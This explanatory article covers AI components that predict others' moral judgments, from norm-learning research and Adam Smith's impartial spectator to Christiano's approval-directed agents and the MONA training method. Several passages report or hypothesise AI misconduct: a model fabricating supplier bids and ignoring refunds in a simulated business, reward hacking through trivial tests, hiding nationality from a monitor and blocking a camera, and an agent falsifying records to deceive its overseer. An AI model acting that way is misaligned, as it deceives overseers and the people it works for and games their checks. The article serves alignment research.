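# Internal moral evaluators: artificial agents that predict how others would judge their actions

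## What an internal moral evaluator is and how it enters a decision

An internal moral evaluator is a component of an artificial agent that estimates how others would judge an action and passes the estimate to the agent's decision process. The agent may be a robot, a program that learns in a simulated world, or a language model that carries out tasks for a company. Adam Smith described the human counterpart in 1759 as an "impartial spectator" whose view people take when they judge their own conduct. Researchers in computer science, law and psychology have since tried to specify or build artificial versions.

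Suppose a large retailer uses a purchasing agent, a program that orders stock and pays invoices. A small supplier's invoice is due on Friday. Paying it two months late would let the retailer keep the money longer, a benefit worth 10 units. The supplier depends on the retailer's orders, so it probably won't complain. The agent's instructions contain nothing about payment dates.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward. Here the reward would be something like the retailer's profit, so paying late would earn more reward. But people in the trade have a norm of paying small suppliers on time. A norm is a shared standard that people expect one another to follow and enforce. When they label late payment unacceptable, they are making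 a classification, which holds whether or not anybody acts on it. A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes on the retailer out of disapproval, from criticism to exclusion or a fine. The supplier might impose one by refusing the next order. A third party, someone who neither paid late nor was owed the money, might also impose one. For example, another supplier who hears about the late payment might ask for cash up front.

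The example is invented, but agents already behave in similar ways in simulations. Andon Labs tests language models by having each one run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists orders, pricing and supplier negotiation among the duties. In a 2026 run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reached a record mean balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that along the way the model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

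Researchers disagree over whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) leaves sanctions out and defines a norm as an instruction for a given context that enough members of a community follow and demand of one another. By this definition, a community that has never punished anyone could still have norms. The demand distinguishes a norm, such as queuing, from a common habit, such as putting milk in coffee. The difference matters for the purchasing agent because punishment of late payers may be rare. An agent that relied on sanctions to identify norms could see a hundred late payments go unpunished and conclude that no norm requires paying on time, even if people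 demand it of one another.

### Four design questions

Anyone who builds an evaluator has to decide whose judgment it models, what data it learns from, how its output affects the agent's choice, and why the agent takes that output into account.

For the late invoice, the judgment could be the supplier's, the retailer's managers', or that of the trade as a whole. It could also come from a classification institution, which is a person, body, text or practice whose labels a group uses to decide what to punish, such as a small claims court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that predicting a community's norms is a different research problem from learning people's preferences. A norm is a durable pattern in a group, and adding up each member's preferences does not recover it. It also matters which group's norms the agent predicts. Krupka and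 Weber (2008), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, point out that punctuality norms may differ a good deal between two populations, and suggest measuring appropriateness separately in each.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz sort the evidence from which people learn norms into explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and expressions of approval or disapproval. All of this evidence is incomplete. People seldom state their norms, someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing an observer could see, and people are rarely praised for routine compliance such as paying an invoice on time. Disapproval is the clearest signal, but it is scarcest in well-behaved communities, where a designer would most like an agent to learn. Designers can also ask people directly. Krupka and Weber had respondents rate each possible action on a four-point scale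 from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and paid them for matching other respondents' ratings. The payment gives respondents a reason to report what the group thinks rather than their own opinions.

When choosing an action, an agent can subtract the evaluator's output from the action's value. The evaluator can also revise an action after the agent has drafted it. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), one language model drafts a message and a separate "normative module", which may run on a stronger model, rewrites it to fit the norm that the module has inferred. This design doesn't require a disapproval score. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, suggests in AI2050's *Community Perspective* that an uncertain model might consult a more specialised model before it acts, or convene "a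 little jury".

The agent might heed the estimate because disapproval leads to losses in something it already pursues, such as profit, or because its designer has made predicted disapproval count against an action even without such losses. The purchasing agent behaves quite differently in the two cases.

### Two decision rules

Suppose the probability that people in the trade would classify the late payment as wrong is 0.9, but the probability that anyone would impose a sanction is only 0.05. A sanction would cost the retailer 40, and paying on time has a value of 0.

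An agent that treats disapproval purely as a business risk follows what one can call the penalty rule. It scores each action *a* as

U(a) − P(sanction) × cost

where U(a) is the gain from the action. Late payment scores 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8. That beats 0, and the agent pays late.

The disapproval rule puts a price on the predicted judgment itself:

U(a) − w × P(classified as wrong)

Here w is a weight the designer chooses. If w is 20, late payment scores 10 − 20 × 0.9 = −8, so the agent pays on Friday.

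Both agents hold the same beliefs about the world, including that people will disapprove but almost certainly do nothing about it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell use "normative competence" for the skill of foreseeing and avoiding sanctions, and "normative compliance" for adhering to a community's classifications even where punishment is unlikely.

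Agents on the two rules also respond to different changes. An agent on the penalty rule starts paying on time once the chance of a sanction passes 0.25, so a public register of late payers could reform it. But it also gains from anything that makes a sanction less likely. If it moves its late payments to suppliers too weak to complain, and the chance of a sanction drops to 0.01, the score rises from 8 to 9.6. An agent on the disapproval rule gains nothing from hiding, but it would gain from a lower estimate by its own evaluator. If it can present the delay as an invoice query, and the evaluator's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the score becomes 10 − 20 × 0.4 = 2 and the late payment goes ahead. The disapproval rule therefore depends on the quality of the evaluator, and also on w, which the designer has to pick with no market price to copy. If w were below about 11, the agent would have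 paid late in the original case too.

The penalty rule is economists' usual account of deterrence. It goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which treats the offender as someone who weighs gains against expected punishment. Li and colleagues give their agents a reward of the same form, the task reward minus a fixed penalty whenever the agent draws a sanction. In their simulated communities, though, every violation draws a sanction at once. The chance of a sanction then equals the chance of a violation, so if the penalty equals the weight, agents on the penalty rule and the disapproval rule would behave identically. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs violations that go unpunished.

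Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the disapproval rule in words. They doubt that fines or lost business carry over easily to machines, but observe that people also punish themselves, through guilt and shame, when they break a rule or imagine others judging that they have. As an analogue, they propose assigning a loss to any action that the agent predicts human communities would judge wrongful in its context.

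Economists had already written down a close relative for people. In Krupka and Weber's formula the value of an action is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money the action brings in, V is the worth of that money to the person, and N(a) runs from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. The number γ measures how much the person cares, as w does for the agent. Krupka and Weber took N from one set of participants and used it to predict the choices of others in dictator games, in which one person decides how to split money with another. Minor changes in how an experimenter presents a dictator game can shift behaviour a lot, and the ratings of appropriateness accounted for much of the shift. Participants gave up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately, and this figure was fairly stable across experiments. So there is some evidence that people act as if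 they had a positive weight on others' judgment, at least in the laboratory and for small sums.

Unlike the probability in the disapproval rule, N(a) reflects how serious a breach is. In Krupka and Weber's example, arriving five minutes late is a smaller offence at a bar with friends than at a funeral. An evaluator that outputs only the probability of a yes-or-no label would penalize a trivial breach as heavily as a grave one if it were equally sure of both. A designer can fix this by making w increase with the seriousness of the breach, but then the evaluator has to estimate seriousness as well.

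### Why designers want such a component

The simplest alternative would be to tell the purchasing agent to pay on time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why such instructions cannot cover every case. They compare an agent's reward function with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would fix what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and economists and legal scholars accepted decades ago that nobody can routinely write one. The parties cannot foresee every situation, thinking them all through takes too much effort, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Reward designers face the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified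 rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

Their main example, taken from earlier work on AI accidents, is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, so when a vase of water is later placed in its path, it knocks the vase over, because its reward depends only on carrying boxes. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that the people around her would blame her for breaking one, and she treats their disapproval as part of the contract.

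A general penalty for disturbing its surroundings would not reliably fix the robot's behavior, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hurt their chances of recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into the machine is as hopeless as writing the complete contract, because norms vary so much with place and context. The robot lacks the worker's ability to predict what the people around her would condemn.

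Instructions for handling the late invoice would be incomplete in the same way. A rule about payment dates would need further rules for a supplier that delivered late itself or has won a court judgment over an older debt. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that the norms and laws that fill gaps in contracts also have gaps, so an agent must often predict how a court or a community would settle an open case. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models, where designers must also translate complex human values into a reward function. Norms also change over time. Hadfield says in the AI2050 interview that human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium", and an equilibrium can shift after training ends.

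A large language model may well have read more about familiar human norms than any person and need no separate evaluator for them, but evidence suggests that this isn't true of local norms. Li and colleagues put language models into simulated cafés and shops with arbitrary hidden norms, such as a zigzag queue or a forbidden door, and let them watch who was sanctioned. They measured how often each model finished its task without violating a norm. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, did so 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its trouble was in discovering the norm. The best human performance on each norm averaged 88%.

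In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, a newcomer had to follow a hidden style norm before other agents would share their answers to exam questions. Newcomers with only a memory of past rounds mostly failed, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a dedicated normative module substantially increased norm-following. However, the modules also copied irrelevant group habits that nobody enforced, and kept copying them when the researchers penalised it.

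These norms were deliberately arbitrary, so a model that fails to guess a zigzag queue may still predict what a small supplier thinks of late payment. The vending-machine run suggests a separate problem. Claude Opus 5 very likely had the information that customers with valid complaints expect refunds, and it was the best of the models Li and colleagues tested at picking up unfamiliar norms. It still ignored the complaints when it was scored on its bank balance. Better prediction alone would not have changed that. A designer who wants the model to pay refunds also has to give the prediction some weight in its choice.

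Suppose an evaluator predicted a community's moral judgments perfectly and the agent always followed them. Would the agent be making moral judgments of its own, or only predicting other people's, including the mistaken ones?

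## Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Gilbert Elliot, a Scottish politician, raised a version of this problem in 1759, a few months after Adam Smith published a theory of how people acquire a conscience. Smith held that people learn to judge themselves from the way others judge them. Elliot asked how people who acquire a conscience this way could ever judge better than the society they learned it from. In response, Smith revised the theory for the second edition in 1761, and he returned to the same chapters for the sixth in 1790. Much of what he wrote about the imagined spectator comes from those revisions.

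### How people come to judge themselves

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith starts with how we judge other people. An onlooker imagines being in someone else's situation and notices what they would feel there. If that feeling roughly matches the one the other person shows, the onlooker approves of it. Smith used the word "sympathy" for sharing any feeling, including joy or anger. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, gives the example of a grown man who weeps over spilled milk. An onlooker who imagines spilling the milk feels only mild annoyance, so the man's grief seems improper.

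To decide whether someone deserves punishment, the onlooker also has to imagine being the people affected. With the late invoice, the onlooker first asks whether they can go along with the retailer's motive of holding on to the money for longer, and then whether they share the supplier's resentment. If they reject the motive and share the resentment, they think the retailer deserves blame. A delay caused by a bank failure might cost the supplier just as much, but the onlooker would find no bad motive behind it.

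Smith thought that a person who grew up alone could no more think about their own character than about the beauty of their own face, because they would have no mirror for either. Other people provide the first mirror. Everyone begins by criticising others, soon finds that others criticise them just as freely, and starts to wonder how their own conduct looks from outside. To find out, they have to view it from outside themselves, which Smith describes as dividing oneself into two persons, one who judges and one who acts.

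At first people judge their conduct from the viewpoint of those around them. Ben-Moshe (2023) explains in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* that they move beyond this because they want to be worthy of approval and come to realise that real onlookers often lack the facts or have something at stake. So they imagine an impartial spectator, an onlooker who knows the facts and has nothing at stake, and ask how their conduct would look to that person. With practice they do this so quickly that they hardly notice.

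### Praise and praiseworthiness

Smith argues that people replace real onlookers with an imaginary one because they naturally want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", by which he means fit to be loved. Someone who wanted only approval would have no reason to do this. Smith therefore separates the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, and the dread of blame from the dread of blameworthiness, which means deserving blame whether or not anyone does the blaming. If people had only the love of praise and the dread of blame, he argues, they would try to look fit for society and would hide their vices.

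Suppose a clerk at the retailer learns that a supplier's computer has lost an invoice, and the clerk deletes the only other copy. The supplier will never ask for the money, so the clerk has no blame to fear. On Smith's account, the clerk will still feel ashamed, because when they view the act as an impartial person would, they find the motive unacceptable. The clerk imagines the contempt others would feel if they knew. Smith thought this feeling could be so strong after a terrible crime that it had led people to confess when nobody suspected them.

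Smith took those confessions to show that the dread of deserving blame can overcome the dread of being blamed. They are weaker evidence than he thought, because he named no cases and added that the criminals hoped to die with the forgiveness of their fellow creatures, which sounds as if they wanted the actual good opinion of other people.

The distinction sharpens the disapproval rule from the previous section, which left open how much the people doing the classifying know. Smith's spectator knows what the agent knows, motives included, so a version closer to his account would score an action as

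U(a) − w × P(an impartial person would condemn *a*, given everything the agent knows)

Under the earlier rule, the purchasing agent could make late payment worthwhile by presenting the delay as an invoice query. A spectator who knows that the query is a pretext would be at least as likely to condemn it as to condemn an open delay, so the agent would pay on time.

The formula leaves out part of Smith's account, though. He sometimes describes blameworthiness as what others would feel if they were better informed, and sometimes as what they *ought* to feel. An evaluator could in principle predict what better-informed people would feel, but it isn't obvious that any prediction about people's feelings settles what they ought to feel.

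Smith thought that actual praise and blame still matter to someone with a good conscience. A wise person takes no pleasure in undeserved praise, he wrote, but may suffer badly from undeserved blame. His example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse had executed for murdering his son. On the scaffold, Calas seemed to mind the disgrace more than the pain, and asked the monk beside him whether he could really believe that Calas was guilty. Part of Smith's explanation is that nobody knows for certain what they are capable of, so other people's distrust strengthens a doubt they already have.

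Smith held that other people's judgments matter to us in proportion to our uncertainty about our own. Poets can never be sure that a poem is good, and by Smith's account the playwright Racine resolved to write no more for the stage after *Phèdre* was coolly received. Because mathematicians can check their proofs, Smith supposed that Newton lost hardly a quarter of an hour's peace when the public neglected his *Principia* for several years.

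### Elliot's objection and Smith's reply

Elliot's letter is lost, but Smith's answer survives. Electronic Enlightenment's *Anniversarial* (2009) dates it to 10 October 1759 and notes that Smith enclosed draft corrections for the second edition. Craig Smith's *Peer Review and the Development of the Impartial Spectator* (2016) describes Elliot's objection as a charge of conventionalism, on which people who get their moral standards from society have no solid basis for criticising its beliefs.

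Adam Smith replied that an imagined spectator can be better placed than real ones. From his desk, distant mountains looked no bigger than the small window he saw them through, and he could compare their size with that of the room only by imagining himself equally far from both. Similarly, people's own interests look too large to them because they are close. A humane European who heard that an earthquake had swallowed China would be sorry and then sleep soundly, but he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith thought benevolence was far too weak to explain this, so the explanation had to be conscience, through which a person recognizes that he is "but one of the multitude".

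Smith's view of where conscience gets its authority changed between editions of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. In the second edition, he still derived most of that authority from public opinion, even though he wrote that conscience "so often and so justly reverses" the public's decisions. By the sixth, he trusted popular opinion less and described the public and conscience as two separate courts. The public's authority rests on the desire for actual praise and the aversion to actual blame, while the authority of conscience rests on the desire to deserve praise and not blame.

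The reply only partly works. Public opinion can go wrong because people lack facts, have a stake, or apply a bad standard. The spectator corrects the first two faults, which is enough to answer Elliot's question in its simplest form, since someone whom the public wrongly accuses can know that the public is mistaken. But the spectator does not correct bad standards. If everyone in a trade, including small suppliers, believes that small suppliers should wait for their money, an onlooker raised in that trade would see nothing wrong with paying them two months late, even with all the facts and no stake.

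The philosopher Adam Ferguson made a related point in an unpublished dialogue, which Craig Smith quotes. If the spectator is well informed, Ferguson asked, "of what is he informed?" If he knows only the facts of the case, he will judge them by whatever standards the person imagining him grew up with. If he also knows what is right and wrong, the theory uses moral knowledge to explain moral knowledge.

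Craig Smith concludes that the revisions do not fully escape the objection. The only thing the spectator knows that real onlookers don't is the person's own thoughts and motives. He doesn't think this ruins the theory, because Adam Smith wanted to explain how people actually experience moral judgment, not to prove eternal moral truths. That is a reasonable defence of a work of psychology, but it is less help to a designer who wants an agent to avoid its community's mistakes.

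### Who is the spectator?

A spectator with better standards than society's would answer Elliot completely, so it matters what kind of spectator Smith had in mind. Scholars disagree about this, and the debate has recently become more active.

Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, gives the most down-to-earth reading, in which Smith's impartial spectators are usually real people who happen to have no stake in a dispute and no favourite. Frazer calls this natural impartiality, and anyone who watches two strangers quarrel over a parking space has it without trying. When people judge themselves or those close to them, they need artificial impartiality, which takes imagination and which they seldom fully achieve. Having no personal stake isn't enough to make someone impartial, since parents gain nothing directly from a playground fight but still tend to side with their own child.

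Frazer's essay appeared in a symposium in *Econ Journal Watch*, where several other contributors also treat the spectator as human. Fleischacker (2016), in *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator: Symposium Remarks*, calls it an "eminently human figure" and admits that this makes it harder for Smith to answer cultural relativism. Carrasco and Fricke (2016), in *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator*, describe it as a normal person who has learned which emotional responses are proper. Mueller (2016), in an essay also titled *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator*, allows more idealisation. He argues that when real onlookers disagree with us, we decide between their views and ours by using a general idea of a perfect spectator, built up from experience of real ones.

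Klein, Swanson and Young (2025), in *The Impartial Spectator Rises*, argue that such readings miss the highest sense of the phrase. They accept that Adam Smith used it in several senses, but think that in the highest it stands for God or for a God-like being they call "Joy". They accuse twelve scholars, listed by Econ Journal Watch, of flattening the idea, Fleischacker and Craig Smith among them. Their main evidence is a paragraph in which Adam Smith distinguishes the "man within the breast", his name for conscience, from the impartial spectator. They complain that most of the twelve skip this paragraph.

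Jack Russell Weinstein, another of the twelve, accepted the journal's invitation to respond. He had already argued in *My Understanding of Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator* (2016) that an imagined figure can know no more than the person imagining it. In *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer* (2026), he adds that readers should take Smith's religious language as metaphor. Klein and Young returned to the disputed paragraph in *Adam Smith's Beholderism Redux* (2026) and added a diagram.

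Smith's revisions don't settle whether the impartial spectator should be read religiously. Matson (2021), in *God, Commerce, and Adam Smith through the Editions*, finds that Smith cut some orthodox Christian doctrine from later editions while his account of conscience became more theological. In the sixth edition, Smith admits that conscience can falter when everyone condemns a person, and that the only effective comfort is then to appeal to the "all-seeing Judge of the world". He places this judge above the "supposed" impartial spectator, which suggests that God and the spectator are different. But a defender of the religious reading can answer that "supposed" marks conscience as a stand-in for a higher spectator.

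Even if Klein and his colleagues are right, their religious reading is of limited help against Elliot's objection. God would not share a trade's bad standards, but a person can consult only their own idea of what God approves, which they formed in the same society as the rest of their conscience. The religious reading therefore gives conscience a standard it can fall short of, but no new way to find out when it does. On Frazer's reading, by contrast, a designer can ask some impartial spectators what they think.

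### The charge of parochialism

Critics call the problem of shared bad standards parochialism. Richardson collects three versions of the charge, from David Golemboski, Fleischacker and Gilbert Harman. In Golemboski's example, someone who grew up in a slaveholding society and applied its norms with perfect impartiality would conclude that slaves should obey their masters.

Fleischacker gives a reason to think that the spectator must share its society's standards. People turn to conscience partly to defend themselves against their neighbours' unfair judgments. It can do this only if it applies basically the same standards as the neighbours do, because otherwise it would not engage with their judgments at all. Fleischacker allows for some correction from within. For example, white Americans might have given up their contempt for Africans if they had known more about them and seen how well that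 contempt served slave owners. But he doubts that new information is enough to reform many corrupt attitudes.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defends Smith by distinguishing closed from open impartiality. Closed impartiality counts only the views of a group's own members, while open impartiality also counts those of disinterested outsiders, who may notice a prejudice that everyone in the group shares. Sen reads Smith as a theorist of open impartiality. Konow (2009), in *Adam Smith and Moral Knowledge*, cites this reading with approval and points out that Smith condemned slavery and infanticide even though he conceded that whole societies had accepted them.

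Golemboski uses Sen's distinction but places Smith on the opposite side from Sen. He argues that if people build their spectator from judgments they have encountered, it cannot represent the views of people they have never met. Richardson replies that a conscience can keep developing, since people who mix with outsiders absorb some of their reactions and can revise their own judgments accordingly.

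Richardson's reply is convincing but limited, because it makes openness depend on whom a person happens to meet. A slave owner who meets only other slave owners, even foreign ones, gets no correction. So Smith's theory allows open impartiality but does not guarantee it. His own condemnation of slavery shows that a person could reach that verdict in the eighteenth century. It is weaker evidence that the imagined spectator led him to it because, as Konow observes, Smith defers to a higher authority in such cases.

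### What an engineer would have to supply

Konow reduces the spectator to three properties: impartiality, information and sympathy. In his account, sympathy also moves the agent to act on the spectator's verdict. A machine modeled on Smith's spectator would probably need a separate component to supply that motivation.

Impartiality may be the easiest to obtain. Konow suggests studying the moral views of "quasi-spectators", real people whose position comes close to the ideal. For the late invoice, these would be people with no connection to the retailer or the supplier. If parochialism is a worry, some should come from other trades and countries.

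The evaluator also needs information about what the agent is actually doing and why. If its only input is the agent's message to the supplier, it has no more information than the public and will treat the invented query as real. In Smith's account, the judge has access to the agent's actions and motives because the two share one mind. Even so, Smith blamed self-deceit for half the disorders of human life and recommended settled general rules as a protection against it. An evaluator that relies on the agent's own summary of its reasons is vulnerable to the same problem.

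Sympathy here means working out what the action is like for the people it affects. Ben-Moshe finds two versions in Smith. In one, I imagine myself in your situation. In the other, I imagine being you, as when someone consoling a bereaved father tries to grieve as that father and not as himself. The evaluator needs the second version, because a large retailer might barely notice a two-month wait for payment of an invoice this size, while a small supplier with wages to pay could go out of business. Whether the evaluator would also have to feel anything is a separate dispute.

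The hardest part of Smith's account to build into an agent is the desire to deserve approval, which Smith could say nature gave to people. Putting a weight on the evaluator's output makes the agent want a favourable output, which is closer to the love of praise. Smith observed that a man who has bribed all the judges learns nothing from their verdict about whether he was in the right, and an agent that misleads its own evaluator is in a similar position. An agent that cared about deserving approval would want its evaluator to have the facts, and a designer could test for this by giving the agent chances to withhold them. Smith's remark about uncertainty also suggests that the agent could ask real people more often when its evaluator's prediction is uncertain.

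Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, instead proposes an AI spectator that a person consults as a second opinion while staying responsible for the decision. It could learn from a wider range of societies than anyone meets in a lifetime, which might make its advice less parochial than the person's own conscience. Tomczak concedes that a system with knowledge of only one society could amplify that society's moral failings. He also sees no way for the person to tell which is better justified when the machine and their conscience disagree. Near the end, he briefly suggests that a decision-making AI could question artificial spectators *within itself*. These would be internal moral evaluators, but he does not say how to train one.

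## Agents guided by predicted or imagined approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent with an internal judge in 2014, nine years before Tomczak suggested one. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, the judge is a particular person, Hugh, rather than an impartial spectator. Hugh is the overseer, the person or system whose approval an agent predicts or learns from. For each action it could take, the agent, Arthur, estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

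### Three ways to handle an invoice

Suppose Arthur is the retailer's purchasing agent and Hugh is the head of purchasing. The small supplier's invoice is due on Friday. Arthur can pay it on time, pay it two months late, or pay it late and falsify the records so that Hugh thinks it was paid on time.

Hugh rates actions from 0 to 1. His ratings of late and on-time payment depend on whether the retailer is short of cash, which Hugh would know but Arthur doesn't. Arthur puts the chance of a shortage at 0.2. Hugh would rate late payment 0.9 in a shortage and 0.2 otherwise, so its expected rating is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. He would rate on-time payment 0.6 in a shortage and 0.9 otherwise, so its expected rating is 0.84. He would rate the falsified records 0.05 in either case.

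| Action | Expected profit | Rating Hugh will give at the end of the quarter | Rating Hugh would give if he knew the facts and thought it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on Friday | 0 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Pay two months late | 8 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Pay late and falsify the records | 7 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

An agent whose goal is profit pays late. An agent whose goal is a good rating from Hugh at the end of the quarter falsifies the records so that Hugh sees extra cash and no late payments. Arthur chooses by the last column, so he pays on Friday.

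In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano's rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest V(a), the extent to which the overseer would consider *a* a good action on reflection. Unlike the disapproval rule, this rule has no separate profit term for the designer to weight, so profit counts exactly as much as Hugh would count it. The hard part for the designer is therefore choosing the overseer. A head of purchasing has a stake in the retailer's profits, but a designer could replace him with a panel of uninvolved people without changing the rule.

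### What Christiano expects to gain

Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many agents without stopping to rate each action. Arthur can consider how Hugh would rate an action if he thought about it for far longer than a real invoice would justify, or if he had help from assistants and powerful computers.

Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If a designer gives an agent the wrong goal, the agent has a reason to hide the mistake, because people who found it would change the goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and people will soon notice unless Hugh approves of hiding it. Similarly, an agent with a goal may calculate that staying on after its users tell it to shut down would serve them better, whereas Arthur shuts down if Hugh would rate that highly.

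An overseer who rates actions also needs to know much less than one who rates outcomes. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. To rate outcomes, Hugh would have to find out which box it is. To rate Arthur's actions, he only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given Arthur's evidence and time. The difference grows with the stakes. Christiano points out that someone who had to rate whole futures might have to judge worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers.

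### An overseer who knows less, is fooled or is influenced

Hugh may still know too little. Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, since Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano replies that Hugh can rate smaller pieces of the work, such as which lines of play to explore, and that Hugh's abilities can grow along with Arthur's. An agent that Hugh already trusts could advise him or oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that this would be enough, but his essay contains no test of it.

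An overseer who knows more than the agent can also lead it to take bad risks. In Christiano's example, the agent, Arthur, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that his overseer, Hugh, knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano wants Hugh's ratings to reflect how bad each outcome would be. If Hugh would give 0.995 to needless caution and 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, waiting has an expected rating slightly above 0.995, compared with 0.99 for driving, so Arthur waits.

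Hugh may also rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that searches widely for high ratings will find such actions. Christiano answers that Arthur's internal steps should follow the same rule as its outward ones. Hugh would not approve of a search for actions he misjudges, so Arthur would not carry one out. This works only if someone can build a capable agent without goal-directed parts, and Christiano thought whether this is possible was probably the most important open question. In the second Arbital essay he adds a worse case, in which training favours actions whose description distorts the reader's judgment. Some researchers consider that fatal to the idea. Christiano fairly regards it as a problem for a broad class of practical systems, but he doesn't solve it.

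The third worry is that Arthur may influence Hugh. Designers might have to teach Arthur what approval is from examples of actions paired with ratings that Hugh typed in. Arthur would then learn that "approval" means whatever Hugh will type in later. Christiano maintains that Arthur would still make no effort to manipulate Hugh, because it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. But he concedes that what Hugh types depends on what Arthur does, and he would not use this version where the stakes are high.

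The invoice shows why his caution is right. Arthur can correctly predict that a deceived Hugh will type 0.9 for the falsified records, so it falsifies them without any separate plan to manipulate him. Arthur has learned from the examples to predict the middle column of ratings instead of the last one. To teach it the last column, Hugh would have to rate proposed actions before Arthur takes them, knowing the facts.

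### MONA: approval one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a training method on a similar idea, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Christiano's proposal as a forerunner. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it, and particularly hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to cheat later.

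In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

r(s, a) + expected future rewards

MONA drops the future rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The first formula passes the reward from a later cheat back to the step that made it possible, while the second rewards that step only according to what the overseer thinks of it at the time. The overseer doesn't have to spot the cheat, as long as the preparation for it looks no better than honest work.

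Arthur consults a model of Hugh every time it acts, whereas MONA uses approval only in training. An agent trained with MONA may contain no explicit prediction of anyone's approval, so it has an internal moral evaluator only in a loose sense.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and then for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. In Filan's *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), a podcast interview, co-author David Lindner gives the example of a test that supplies an empty list and expects zero, followed by code that always returns zero. Models trained this way earned high rewards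 but did badly on separate, thorough tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

The second setting was about loans. A model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, the rewrite was favourable. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model emphasised how little money the teacher had left over. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about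 as well as it could without that information.

A mistake in one run makes the loan result harder to interpret. The researchers rewarded mentions of nationality when they meant to penalise them, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid nationality. So pressure from the monitor probably did not cause the hiding. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training.

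The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's released data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

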